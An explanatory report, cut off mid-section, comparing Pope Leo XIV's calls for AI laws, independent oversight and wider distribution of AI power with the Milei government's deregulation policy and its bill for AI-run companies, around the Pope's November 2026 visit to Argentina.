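# Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation and the Milei government's deregulation policy in Argentina, November 2026

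## The papal visit and the two positions on AI

Pope Leo XIV and the government of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, disagree about whether states should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Pope wants legal rules and independent oversight, and he wants the power that AI confers to be shared more widely. The government does not intend to write such rules and sees their absence as a competitive advantage that will attract AI companies to Argentina.

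Leo visited Argentina from 8 to 11 November 2026. Before the visit, Román Lejtman compared the two positions in *Durante su gira por Argentina, León XIV desplegará su perspectiva* (2026), published on the news site Infobae. The day after the Pope left, Antonio L. Martínez, who teaches computing at a university in Buenos Aires, contrasted them more sharply in Perfil's *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026).

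### Leo XIV and Catholic social teaching

Leo XIV, born Robert Prevost in Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. He served for years as a bishop in Peru, and the cardinals elected him in May 2025. He chose his papal name partly with technology in mind. In *Discurso de Su Santidad el Papa León XIV* (2025), an address to a world meeting of grassroots movements, he gave as one of his reasons *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, written during the industrial revolution. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope to the Church and often to the wider public. Leo XIV signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on AI and the human person, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

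Leo XIV likens his approach to AI to Leo XIII's approach to industry in the 1890s. He told the movements that Leo XIII wrote about the condition of workers and paid little attention to industrial machinery or new sources of energy. Leo XIV blamed bad management of technological progress for the damage that new technologies do to poor people, and he said the matter should not be left to political, scientific and academic elites alone. People who blame management tend to ask for better institutions, and he has since done roughly that.

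*Rerum Novarum* is the usual starting point of Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, property, the economy and the state. This teaching rests mainly on four principles. The dignity of the person means that every human being has a worth that nobody has to earn and no economic gain can outweigh. The common good is the set of conditions that allows all members of a community to live well, including those who would fare badly even when the average is good. Solidarity is the duty to support one another, especially the weakest. Subsidiarity means that a larger body such as the state should let families, associations, firms and local governments do what they can for themselves, and should help them where they cannot.

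Subsidiarity partly supports Milei's position. Leo XIII defended private property and attacked socialism in the same letter in which he defended workers. A Catholic could argue for few and modest AI rules without contradicting Catholic social doctrine. An unaccountable market is much harder to reconcile with that doctrine, and in the 2025 address Leo XIV repeated a sentence from his predecessor, Francis, that rejects "the absolute autonomy of markets".

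### Milei and Sturzenegger

Milei, an economist who has been president since December 2023, describes himself as an anarcho-capitalist. In its pure form, anarcho-capitalism holds that markets and private contracts could replace the state altogether. His program in office has been more limited. He has staked his presidency on cutting public spending to bring down inflation, as the Associated Press reporters Isabel Debre and Nicole Winfield wrote in The Daily News' *Pope arrives in Argentina* (2026). They also quote him recently calling social justice "a horror", a "moral aberration" and "theft". In 2025, Leo had praised Leo XIII as the first pope to state plainly that the struggle for social justice was of fundamental importance to the Church. So the two men would have disagreed strongly even if neither had spoken about AI.

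Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, is an economist and former head of the central bank. He is the main promoter of a bill that would replace Argentina's 1972 company law and, among other things, create a type of company that AI can run. Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce, in a speech that Lejtman quotes, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence". His government's AI policy also includes offering investors the new company type and a competitive tax regime for the sector.

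In the same speech, Milei said that regulation should never come before the fact (*ex ante*), and that the most he could accept was regulation after the fact (*ex post*). The dispute centers on this distinction and on a few terms from company law.

### The main terms

*Ex ante* regulation sets requirements that a producer or user must meet before a product is sold or used, such as licences, tests or impact assessments. *Ex post* regulation applies only after harm has occurred, mostly through liability and penalties. A restaurant is subject to both, since the city inspects the kitchen before it opens and a customer who falls ill from the food can sue afterwards. Milei's position on AI amounts to giving up *ex ante* regulation and keeping, at most, *ex post* liability.

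This argument has some merit. Inspections cost every restaurant money, including the clean ones, and an inspector has to know beforehand what makes people ill. Knowing the risks beforehand is very hard with a technology that changes every few months. But lawsuits also have problems. They begin only after someone is ill, and they help only customers who can show where the illness came from, identify who is responsible and collect the money. Money also can't repair some harms, such as a death.

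An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps without constant human direction. A chatbot can list suppliers of paper cups, while an agent can also compare their prices, place the order, pay for it and complain when the delivery is late. Under the government's bill, a company could leave its ordinary operations to such agents and employ nobody, according to Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026). In the bill, such a company is a *sociedad automatizada* (automated company), and Milei calls it a "non-human corporation" in English.

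Legal personality is the capacity to own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. People and companies have it, but a delivery robot does not, so a pedestrian it knocks over must sue its owner or maker.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its remaining debts. If two investors each put $10,000 into a company that then causes $1 million in damage, the victims can claim whatever the company owns, which may be $20,000 or less. They normally cannot claim the investors' houses and savings, unless a court finds that the investors abused the company form. The rule encourages investment, since people invest more readily when they cannot lose everything, but it leaves part of the cost of accidents with the people who suffer them.

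Together these definitions show that a purely *ex post* policy is weakest when the responsible party cannot pay in full, because if the law sets no conditions beforehand, protection depends on liability afterwards. Compulsory insurance would close much of this gap, but a duty to insure before starting business is itself a light *ex ante* rule.

Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Leo has warned against granting legal personality to AI systems themselves, because this could hide human responsibility and leave injured people to face "a faceless entity". In the bill, the legal person is the company, as with any other firm, and the AI runs it, so no machine would acquire rights of its own. The difference may be slight for someone with a claim against the company unless an identifiable human is responsible for it. Argentine senators discussed this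 point in August.

### Timeline, May to November 2026

- **May.** Leo signs *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May and the Vatican publishes it on 25 May. In the same month the Argentine government sends Congress its company bill.
- **June.** Milei and Sturzenegger publish an article in the *Financial Times* in which they promise to keep AI unregulated and argue for the new company types.
- **24 June.** Sturzenegger defends the bill in the Senate. He sees no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe than others, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. The objections concern liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, as Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, records.
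- **11 August.** The governing bloc revives the committee debate after a pause, Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports.
- **20 August.** El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) carries an announcement by Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate. The bloc will amend the bill so that a human being or a legal entity must answer for each automated company.
- **2 October.** The bill is still in committee, according to Abel.
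- **Northern autumn.** Milei sets out his views on AI at the United Nations, at a foundation's event in New York and at the US Chamber of Commerce.
- **30 October.** Leo addresses AI experts at the Vatican. He speaks against legal personality for AI agents and calls for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability.
- **8 November.** Leo arrives in Buenos Aires from Uruguay, meets Milei in private for half an hour and addresses the authorities.
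- **9 November.** At the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina (UCA), Leo tells an audience from the world of work that the algorithm cannot replace human discernment, a sentence that La Nación's *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) singles out.
- **11 November.** Leo leaves for Peru.
- **12 to 13 November.** Perfil publishes Martínez's column.

### Why the visit was delicate

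Leo's visit to Argentina was the first by a pope in 39 years, as MercoPress' *Leo XIV, before Milei* (2026) notes. John Paul II made the previous one in 1987. Francis, an Argentine and former archbishop of Buenos Aires, was pope from 2013 until his death in 2025 but never returned to Argentina during that time, so people were going to compare whatever Leo did there with Francis's absence.

Milei once called Francis the "representative of evil on Earth", but on 8 November he welcomed Leo with a tribute to Francis as an "exceptional figure" and the most important Argentine in history. In the days before the visit, ministers had played down the chance of a clash. Sandra Pettovello, the minister of human capital, told a Buenos Aires radio station that there was no way the Pope was coming to comment on local politics. But Argentina's Catholic bishops have been among the strongest critics of the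 government's austerity, according to MercoPress, so almost anything a pope said about poverty or pensions was likely to sound like support for them.

The timing was also awkward for the company bill. Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that by late August the government had already been defeated over a land law, had seen several other deregulation measures stall, and was negotiating changes to the company reform to win votes. Debre and Winfield add that Milei's combative style has cost him allies in Congress and public support. Leo drew two and a half million people on 9 November alone, according to Perfil's *El Papa León XIV le puso un límite al algoritmo* (2026). Even if that count is too high, few politicians short of votes would choose to quarrel publicly with so popular a visitor.

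Leo also had reasons for restraint. A pope travels as a head of state as well as a religious leader, and by convention a visiting head of state does not attack the host. His speech to the authorities mentioned neither Milei nor the government. The Argentine press still read several passages as allusions to the president's cuts and to the tone of his attacks on opponents. Those readings may well be right, but they are inferences from general statements. The encyclical and the address of 30 October are better guides to what Leo wants from governments on AI, because he discusses the subject directly in both.

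## What the Pope asks governments to do about AI

Leo XIV's May encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, has more than 240 numbered paragraphs, and its requests to governments are scattered among passages on theology, the history of doctrine and personal conduct. Paragraph 106 comes closest to a summary. Leo writes there that abstract appeals to ethics are not enough, and he asks for strong laws, independent supervision, users who understand what they are using, and politicians who do not leave the matter to others. In paragraph 110 he adds that regulation alone is not enough either, because he also wants to free AI from monopolies.

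Leo XIV (2026) said when he presented the letter on 25 May that he had listened to scientists, engineers, parents and teachers, and to public officials who had kept looking for just rules. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading AI company, also spoke at the launch. Leo was evidently willing to talk with the industry whose power he wants the law to limit.

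### Legal rules

Leo addresses his call for laws mainly to states, and in paragraph 72 also to transnational institutions. In paragraph 5 he calls for regulatory tools that can uphold justice and curb the distorting effects of technological power. He bases this call on the common good, and writes in paragraph 63 that public authorities must reconcile the interests of different groups with justice and not leave the weakest behind.

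In paragraph 106, the Pope argues that AI spreads faster than the norms and institutions that could govern it, and that if politicians wait, the people who control data, infrastructure and computing power will impose their own rules. On this view, a country without AI legislation still has AI rules, but companies write them through their terms of service and model settings, and voters cannot change them.

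Leo never uses the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*, but he wants both kinds of rule. In paragraph 14 he lists assessing human and social impact among good practices. In paragraph 106 he defends rigorous evaluation and, at times, slower adoption, and in paragraph 109 he writes that social justice has to shape the design of a system from the start. A policy that only compensated victims afterwards would not meet those requests. But he names no licence, test or authority, so his words would fit either a full licensing regime or a short statute requiring developers to publish an impact assessment before a release.

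On some subjects he gives legislators more to work with.

| Paragraph | Subject | What Leo asks for | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | Data | Regulation of ownership, so that data does not lie solely in private hands | Who should hold it instead |
| 137 | Online content | Norms that make the selection of content more transparent and protect personal data | What platforms must disclose, and to whom |
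| 142 | Children online | Age limits, duties for service providers, protection against sexual exploitation | The age and the penalties |
| 164 | Automated decisions on credit, hiring and services | Decisions that people can understand and contest | Which body hears the complaint |
| 171 | Profiling and surveillance | Clear rules, ways to appeal, proportionate limits on intrusive technology | Which uses to forbid |
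| 200 | Weapons | Human control of lethal force, and records that allow investigators to reconstruct each decision | The form of the international framework |

The age limit is the closest of the requests to a clause that a parliament could vote on, but it doesn't specify an age. The other requests are aims that legislators can check a draft law against but cannot copy into it.

### Independent oversight

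In paragraphs 102 to 105, Leo XIV says he fears that exclusion by an algorithm looks neutral and objective, which makes it hard to dispute. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, for example, the clerk who tells her did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and the developer who sold the bank the software has never heard of her. Leo asks for accountability, so that people can identify who must explain a decision, justify it, monitor it and repair any harm. He wants clear responsibilities at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on its results.

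The Pope gives his fullest list of measures in paragraph 71: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. In paragraph 80 he adds public oversight of the use of data and technology.

Leo bases much of what he asks on subsidiarity, a principle that also gives Milei's side some support. Popes have usually invoked it against a state that smothers families and associations, and Leo repeats that warning. But he argues that in the digital economy, large companies have replaced the state as the highest level. They decide who gets access, what people see and on what terms they trade. In his view, governments must therefore limit these companies to protect the lower levels, and in paragraph 69 he denies that subsidiarity excuses the state from acting.

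Leo's argument for oversight depends on how closely a company's power resembles a government's. It is strongest where a system makes decisions about people who are not its customers. In a city where most employers screen candidates with the same software, for example, a job applicant never chose that software and can't avoid it. The argument is weaker where customers have a choice, because a defender of markets can fairly reply that, unlike a taxpayer dealing with the tax office, a dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to a competitor.

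He also wants oversight to cover the values built into AI models. Leo does not oppose alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, but he writes in paragraph 107 that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine the morality. He wants the ethical frameworks that developers use to be discussed openly and judged against shared standards of social justice. A government that supervises a chatbot's values could impose its own, a risk Leo does not address directly. But he says in paragraph 132 that truthful information does not come from centralized control, and in paragraph 108 he wants communities and associations to take part in oversight, so he is presumably not asking the state to decide which opinions are acceptable.

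Leo does not say from whom the overseers should be independent, who should appoint and pay them, or whether they may stop a product, so legislators would have to settle these questions. A regulator with the power to block a release would satisfy his wording, but so might a university panel that publishes critical reports, which would worry companies far less.

### A wider distribution of power

Leo's third demand rests on the universal destination of goods, the doctrine that God gave the goods of the earth to all people. Under this doctrine, private property is legitimate but always subordinate to everyone's right to use those goods. In paragraph 67, Leo extends the doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He writes that when these stay in a few hands without adequate sharing, the imbalance contradicts the doctrine.

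This is probably where Leo is furthest from Milei. Leo starts from a common claim on the world's goods and judges private ownership by what it does for that claim, while an anarcho-capitalist puts property rights first and asks what could justify a state that interferes with them.

In paragraph 108, Leo proposes managing data as a common or shared good, because it comes from many contributors. In 109 he asks for universal access to the technologies and to the education needed to use them. In 163 he writes that societies can no longer rely solely on the "invisible hand" of the market, and he calls for international cooperation in favor of the most vulnerable countries. In 164 he proposes using taxation, social protection and industrial policy to correct concentrations of wealth and power. In 178 he gives the example of health data. Whoever controls the health data of entire peoples can decide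 before anyone else where medicines and investment go, and he describes this as a new form of colonialism.

The Pope calls the whole program "disarming" AI. He applies the term to weapons, but also to ending the race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and to rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern.

The demand that data be managed as a common good is the least specific of the three, and the least clear about whom it addresses. It could mean a public trust for hospital records, a levy on companies that train models on other people's writing, or a right for each person to take their data elsewhere. These schemes have different drawbacks and would hurt different groups. Leo says only that people need to think creatively about this. He doesn't ask governments to break up companies, require that models be open to the public, or build public computing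 centers, although a government could cite him in support of any of these.

### Babel and Nehemiah

Two biblical stories connect these demands. In Genesis, a people with a single language set out to build a tower that reaches the heavens and to make a name for themselves, but they end up scattered over the earth and unable to understand one another. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court hears that Jerusalem still lies in ruins after the exile. He gets the king's permission to return, inspects the damage in silence, calls the families together and gives each a section of the wall to rebuild.

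Leo XIV sets out the contrast in paragraphs 7 to 10 and comes back to it throughout the letter. In paragraph 9 he says that the primary choice is not between a yes and a no to technology. It concerns how people build:

- **Who builds.** At Babel everyone works on one project in one direction. In Jerusalem priests, artisans, heads of households and young people all do part of the work. Leo's present-day equivalents, in paragraph 13, include scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers, legislators and popular movements.
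- **Who decides.** The builders of Babel follow a plan that leaves no room for differences. Nehemiah listens before he coordinates, and Leo stresses that he did not impose solutions from above.
- **Who answers for the result.** Genesis names no architect of the tower. The Book of Nehemiah records which families repaired which stretch, so that anyone who found a gap would know whom to ask. Leo does not spell out this detail, but it fits his demand in paragraph 105 for identifiable responsibility at every stage.

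Nehemiah held a royal commission and organized the work, so the story allows for a public authority, but it doesn't show how strong that authority should be. A critic of regulation could also argue that one global authority with one set of standards looks more like Babel than a hundred competing firms do. Leo could reply in two ways. In paragraph 64 he asks for international institutions that respect the diversity of peoples, and in paragraph 95 he says that a few companies control the platforms, the data and the computing power. The comparison to Babel therefore depends on whether control of AI is that concentrated. If good AI became cheap enough for any town or small company to run its own, much of the resemblance would disappear.

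### Work during automation

Leo discusses work in chapter four (paragraphs 148 to 169). According to Redes Cristianas' *El Papa León XIV pide al gobierno que tome medidas para proteger* (2026), Thomas Reese, a former editor of the magazine *America*, found this unsurprising because Catholic social teaching has always stressed protecting workers.

Leo XIV begins with the value of work apart from pay. He writes that through work people mature, form relationships, support their families and contribute to a community. A technically advanced society that employed only a small fraction of its people would therefore harm the rest, even if it fed and housed them well. In paragraph 149 he accepts financial assistance to the poor in emergencies but says it cannot be the only response. This puts him at odds with the popular proposal to respond to automation by taxing AI profits and sending everyone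 a cheque, though he does not rule out such payments entirely. In paragraph 153 he includes progressive redistribution and new rights of access to essential goods among the tools societies will need, and in paragraph 154 he asks for new thinking about work and citizenship where jobs become scarce.

On unemployment, Leo follows John Paul II, who called it a grave evil and, on a massive scale, a social calamity for which the state bears particular responsibility. Leo thinks the fear of rapid job losses is legitimate in some settings. He also sees harm to people who keep their jobs, from automated surveillance, loss of skills and a pace set by machines. His general rule, in paragraph 152, is that societies should protect employment and that higher profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs. He welcomes machines that take over arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks. But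 many people, such as miners, earn their living from those tasks, and Leo gives no test for distinguishing automation that relieves workers from automation that sacrifices their jobs.

The Pope's most practical passage is paragraph 156. He writes that it is not enough to react after jobs have disappeared, and proposes that verifiable measures to protect employment, retraining and workers' participation accompany every introduction of automation and AI. He asks states for continuous training open to everyone, so that individuals do not bear the whole burden of adapting. He asks firms to include the quality and dignity of work among their indicators of success. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says that the state should support business activity by creating conditions that favor employment, and that governments should use measures of progress besides gross domestic product. In paragraph 155, he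 calls on political leaders, unions, businesses and scientists to develop shared regulations quickly, including at the international level.

Under such a rule, an insurer that wanted to replace 40 claims handlers with AI agents would need a verifiable plan for those workers before replacing them, which makes the rule a form of *ex ante* regulation. Legislators would still have to decide who checks the plans, whether a bakery that installs an ordering app needs one, and what happens when retraining fails. Leo also does not address a common concern among economists, that employers may hire fewer people if the law makes it expensive to replace them later.

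### The August address to legislators

Leo XIV (2026) raised these themes with legislators in *Ai Partecipanti al Meeting dell'International Catholic Legislators Network*. The network offers training and contacts to Christians in public office. Leo received its members in the Vatican's Clementine Hall on 21 August, during an annual meeting on human dignity and AI.

Pope Leo XIV told legislators that the world needs political authority with a conscience and innovation guided by charity, according to El Pregonero's *La IA debe servir al bien común y no dominar a la humanidad* (2026). He said that only then would AI serve the common good and not rival humanity. *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports that he called on the legislators to establish oversight of the technology.

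The demand about workers comes from the same speech. Redes Cristianas' *León XIV reclama leyes que impidan subordinar la dignidad de los trabajadores* carries a summary by Noticias Obreras, a Spanish Catholic publication on working life. The headline is about laws to stop the subordination of workers' dignity to algorithms, but the summary is broader. According to the summary, Leo wanted legislation that would direct AI toward the common good, protect human rights and keep technical efficiency from overriding the dignity of people, including workers. Other outlets emphasized different parts of the speech. InfoVaticana's headline, *León XIV pide a los legisladores proteger el matrimonio y la familia* (2026), is about marriage and the family, while the Costa Rican daily La Nación, in *El Papa pide evitar que la IA sea 'otro vehículo de colonialismo'*, led with his warning against ideological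 and economic colonialism. The encyclical comes much closer to a program for employment law than the August speech, which does not amount to one.

A week later, on 28 August, Leo spoke to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration. He called it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (Hale, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*). He returned to algorithms and human judgment in his UCA speech in November.

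### The October address to AI experts

Leo XIV gave his fullest later statement, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, on 30 October 2026 in the Hall of the Consistory at the Vatican. In the official text on the Vatican's website, he names the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, as the organizer and welcomes participants from many countries. Some accounts instead describe the audience as experts of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. That association probably comes from the institute's head, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*).

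Leo made five points. He first said that the future of AI is not already fixed, so people have a duty to guide its applications, change them and, where necessary, refuse them. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also repeated that the benefits of AI must reach those most in need. The other three points added to the encyclical.

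**Legal personality.** *Magnifica Humanitas* does not discuss legal personality for AI. In October Leo XIV rejected both legal personality and rights for AI systems, giving two reasons. He said that machines are instruments and quoted paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he had written that they have no experiences, no body, no joy or pain and no inner knowledge of responsibility. He also warned of a "faceless entity" with no human being answerable behind it.

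The first reason is weaker than it may seem, because companies feel no joy or pain either, and the law has treated them as persons for centuries for convenience. The case against legal personality for AI therefore depends mostly on the second reason. A supporter of legal personality could answer that an AI system with its own compulsory insurance fund might pay victims sooner than a ten-year search for the guilty programmer would. But accountability in Leo's sense also includes explaining a decision and correcting its cause, which a fund cannot do. If the people behind the system lose nothing when it causes harm, they also have less reason to prevent the next accident. This argument applies to any legal form that shields the people in charge, including the automated company in the Argentine bill.

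AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), a Japanese report from AFP, summarizes his position as a demand that the humans who develop AI agents take clear responsibility for what the agents do. In the encyclical, he also assigns responsibility to the people who deploy a system and rely on it. If only developers were liable, courts could not hold a company responsible for using a sound agent recklessly.

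Leo said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must always stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. He gave the examples of a list of suspects and a border-control database, where a person can be reduced to an entry in a file. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

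Here Leo went further than in his May encyclical. In paragraphs 198 to 200 he forbids people to entrust lethal decisions to machines and asks for traceable decisions and a shared international framework, but he does not call for a ban on a class of weapons. Campaigners had long been asking for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, as Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) recounts. The ban is Leo's most specific request to governments on AI, since it has a subject, a forum and a month.

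**International institutions.** Leo said that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions able to put them into practice, above all effective international ones. In his account, common standards and independent supervision would allow others to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to obtain remedies for harm. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) made this need its headline, but in the official text Leo called it "perhaps" the most urgent challenge.

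The Pope did not specify what form an AI authority should take. It could be a new agency with inspectors, a branch of the United Nations or a treaty that national regulators enforce. The obstacle is that any of these would need states to cooperate. In paragraph 201 of the encyclical, he himself writes that the institutions of international cooperation are weaker than they were and that states often lack the will to reform them.

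### Objections and Leo's answers

In paragraph 3, Leo XIV addresses the general objection that popes should stay out of worldly matters, which would include AI. He recalls that critics told Leo XIII to keep to eternal life, and that Leo XIII answered that nobody can preach the Gospel while ignoring how people actually live. In paragraph 24, Leo XIV writes that social doctrine "does not claim to supplant the responsibilities of politics or institutions" and that it supplies principles for judgment rather than technical solutions. He also concedes, in paragraph 98, that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that even developers understand their systems only in part.

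This is a reasonable division of labor, but he does not always keep to it. He makes economic claims when he writes that wealthy societies automate rapidly and chaotically, or that anyone who expects new technology to benefit everyone automatically is ignoring the evidence. An economist can dispute these claims without disputing anything about human dignity. The urgency of several of his demands, especially those on concentration and jobs, depends on how accurate such claims are.

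The same division of labor explains much of the vagueness. In paragraph 26 Leo cites Paul VI, who thought it unrealistic to expect one answer from the Church that would suit every country, and in paragraph 27 he says that social doctrine is not a handbook of norms to apply. This makes sense for a letter addressed to the whole world, since Honduras may not be able to afford an oversight body that works in Germany. But it also lets politicians with very different plans claim to follow him. He excludes little besides leaving AI to companies and the market, and he leaves open the details that legislators and lobbyists usually fight over.

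The objection closest to the Argentine government's concerns is that regulation hinders innovation. Leo says in paragraph 106 that prudence and a slower pace do not mean opposing progress. In paragraph 164 he writes that his criteria make innovation "civilized and humane" and do not curb it, and in paragraph 181 he asks for institutions that can regulate without stifling. Those are statements of intention, and most regulators would say the same about their own rules. He does not consider the harm a delay can do. If a safety review holds back a good diagnostic system for a year, some patients, who may well be poor, will miss a diagnosis it could have given them. A fuller defense would have to weigh those patients against the people an unreviewed system would harm. The answer will probably differ between a medical device and a program that recommends films.

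Competition between countries makes regulation harder, because a state that adopts strict rules on its own may lose companies to a neighbor with none. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Leo's appeal for common international strategies, in paragraph 163 and again in October, is a sensible response, because companies cannot escape rules that apply everywhere. Until such rules exist, a government may hope to gain by not regulating, and that hope is part of the Milei government's economic policy.

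## What was said during the visit and how the government responded

In Argentina, Leo said much less about AI than he had at the Vatican. He discussed it in one passage of his UCA speech on 9 November, within a longer argument about work. The day before, he had spoken to Argentina's economic policymakers.

### The speech to the authorities

Leo addressed Argentina's political leaders on 8 November at the Palacio Libertad, a state cultural center in Buenos Aires, with Milei present. He told them that the economy must serve the person and that those who hold power must recognize its limits. NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026) notes that he repeated the sentence about the economy at UCA the next day. The site's headline on the first speech was about his call to defend disabled people. The subject is sensitive for the government because Milei vetoed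 a law increasing support for disabled people in August 2025, and Congress overrode him the following month.

Milei could accept both of Leo's general statements. An economist who believes that free prices and low taxes do most to reduce poverty will say that deregulation is how an economy serves people. A president who wants a smaller state can say that he is limiting power, since he is limiting his own government's. But in the encyclical, Leo worries at least as much about the power of large technology companies as about the state's, and a smaller state does nothing to limit those companies. Someone who heard only the speech of 8 November could have missed this difference.

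Milei paid a generous tribute to Francis in his speech, which probably made the rest of the visit easier. But the tribute did not bring the two sides closer on policy, because Milei can admire Francis as a historical figure without accepting anything he taught about markets. The half-hour private meeting does not show whether Milei and Leo moved closer on AI, because any account of what they said about it would have to come from one of them or their staff.

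### The audience at UCA

The meeting with the world of work took place on the university's campus in Puerto Madero, a redeveloped dock district, a few hours after Leo's open-air Mass in Palermo. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) puts attendance at more than 700, de la Rosa's *Papa León XIV en Argentina* at about 1,000, and Perfil's *Entre zambas y aplausos, el mundo del trabajo se reunió* (2026), reported from the hall, at almost 1,200.

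The mix of people in the audience matters more than the number, because employers, union officials and waste pickers have different interests and Leo had something to say to each of them. According to the Vatican's text of the speech, *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (Leo XIV, 2026), he greeted workers, employers, members of unions and popular movements, and the university's teachers. Popular movements organize people who mostly work outside formal employment, such as the *cartoneros*, who collect cardboard and other recyclables from the streets.

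The archbishop of Buenos Aires, Jorge García Cuerva, told Leo to feel at home, according to *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (Lejtman, 2026). Dante Braida, the bishop of La Rioja, then introduced the audience. Five people spoke about their working lives, including a Guaraní teacher from Pichanal, in the north, who is pictured in *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social* (Moreno, 2026). Verónica San Martín, a *cartonera* who heads a recyclers' cooperative in La Plata, received the most applause of the five, Perfil reports.

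Before Leo spoke about algorithms, his audience had heard from people whose work is physical, local and often badly paid. AI agents threaten office jobs more directly than cardboard sorting. But an office worker who loses a job may end up competing for informal work, and Leo's argument covers both groups.

### From dignity to employment

Leo began with the religious meaning of work. He quoted *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical, which teaches that people share in the Creator's work by working. He concluded that work is not an instrument of conflict and that everyone's contribution helps to build society. A Marxist would disagree, since this treats the interests of employers and workers as reconcilable. But in the same passage, Leo said that where a few people dominate, work turns into exploitation and workers are valued only for their efficiency.

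Leo then turned to human dignity, saying that the human being is the author, center and end of economic life, according to the Spanish text in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026). He admitted that this may sound theoretical, then explained what it means for someone without a job. He said unemployment is a real tragedy for those who suffer it because, besides taking away their income, it gravely wounds their dignity, prevents them from contributing and pushes them into exclusion.

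This seems to conflict with the doctrine that human worth does not have to be earned, because under that doctrine losing a job cannot reduce a person's worth. The most sensible reading is that the person's worth stays the same but society fails to respect it. A healthy 40-year-old whom nobody will hire is still worth as much as anyone, but the people around her treat her as though they had no use for her.

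Leo then made employment a test of economic policy, repeating from the encyclical that access to work for all must remain a priority and is a criterion for judging the human quality of a model of development. By this test, a government could lower inflation, balance its budget and attract billions in investment and still do badly if too few people found work. This was awkward for Milei, who asks voters to judge him mostly on inflation. Correo's *Privar a una persona del trabajo es herir su dignidad* (2026) reported the speech alongside an estimate by CEPA, an Argentine research center, that the country had lost 465,811 registered private jobs.

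People can disagree about how a government should pass the test. Leo asked that everyone have access to work, which does not require the state to employ everyone. He also did not say how long a government may take, so a supporter of Milei could argue that hiring will recover once inflation is low and dismissals are cheaper, and that the test should be applied in five years.

### Private property and social justice

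Leo praised employers as creators of jobs who invest their own capital and often risk what they own, and he described business as a noble vocation. His praise was conditional on their respecting the social function of property and capital, which means that owners have duties to society in how they use what they own. According to El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), which carries the report by Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, he said that a company that treats profit as its only measure of success becomes dehumanized and turns into a "structure of sin". The term, which John Paul II popularized, describes an arrangement that grows out of many people's wrongdoing and makes further wrongdoing more likely.

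Leo cited Enrique Shaw, a Catholic businessman and one of UCA's founders, as an example of the kind of employer he had in mind. Shaw thought a company should be a true community of people who grow together, as well as a means of producing goods and accumulating capital. Leo asked employers for "ethical investment" that prioritizes the environment and the dignity of labor.

A company with owners, customers and suppliers but no employees could hardly be a community in Shaw's sense. Leo did not draw this conclusion, and his praise of Shaw was not a comment on Argentine company law. But his idea of a good firm is very far from the automated company in the government's bill.

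Leo and Milei differed even more on social justice. Perfil's headline summarized the speech as putting social justice ahead of private property. Leo recalled Francis's "three Ts", *tierra, techo y trabajo* (land, housing and work), as demands of social justice, and Perfil reports that this drew the loudest applause of the afternoon. Milei, whom Leo did not name, has called social justice theft.

### Unions, informal workers and the state

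Leo called unions indispensable when they defend people without a voice and resist the treatment of labor as a commodity. He also asked them to look constantly to the margins of society and bring in workers who are precarious, informal or shut out of the formal system. This is a fair criticism of any union movement that mainly protects people with registered jobs. A freelance translator, for example, may lose every client to AI without any union knowing.

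He praised *cartoneros*, peasants and artisans for organizing their own solutions instead of waiting passively for help from the state. He also recognized unpaid housework and the people who look after children in poor neighborhoods without pay. He then restated the principle of subsidiarity as a limit on large corporations as well as the state.

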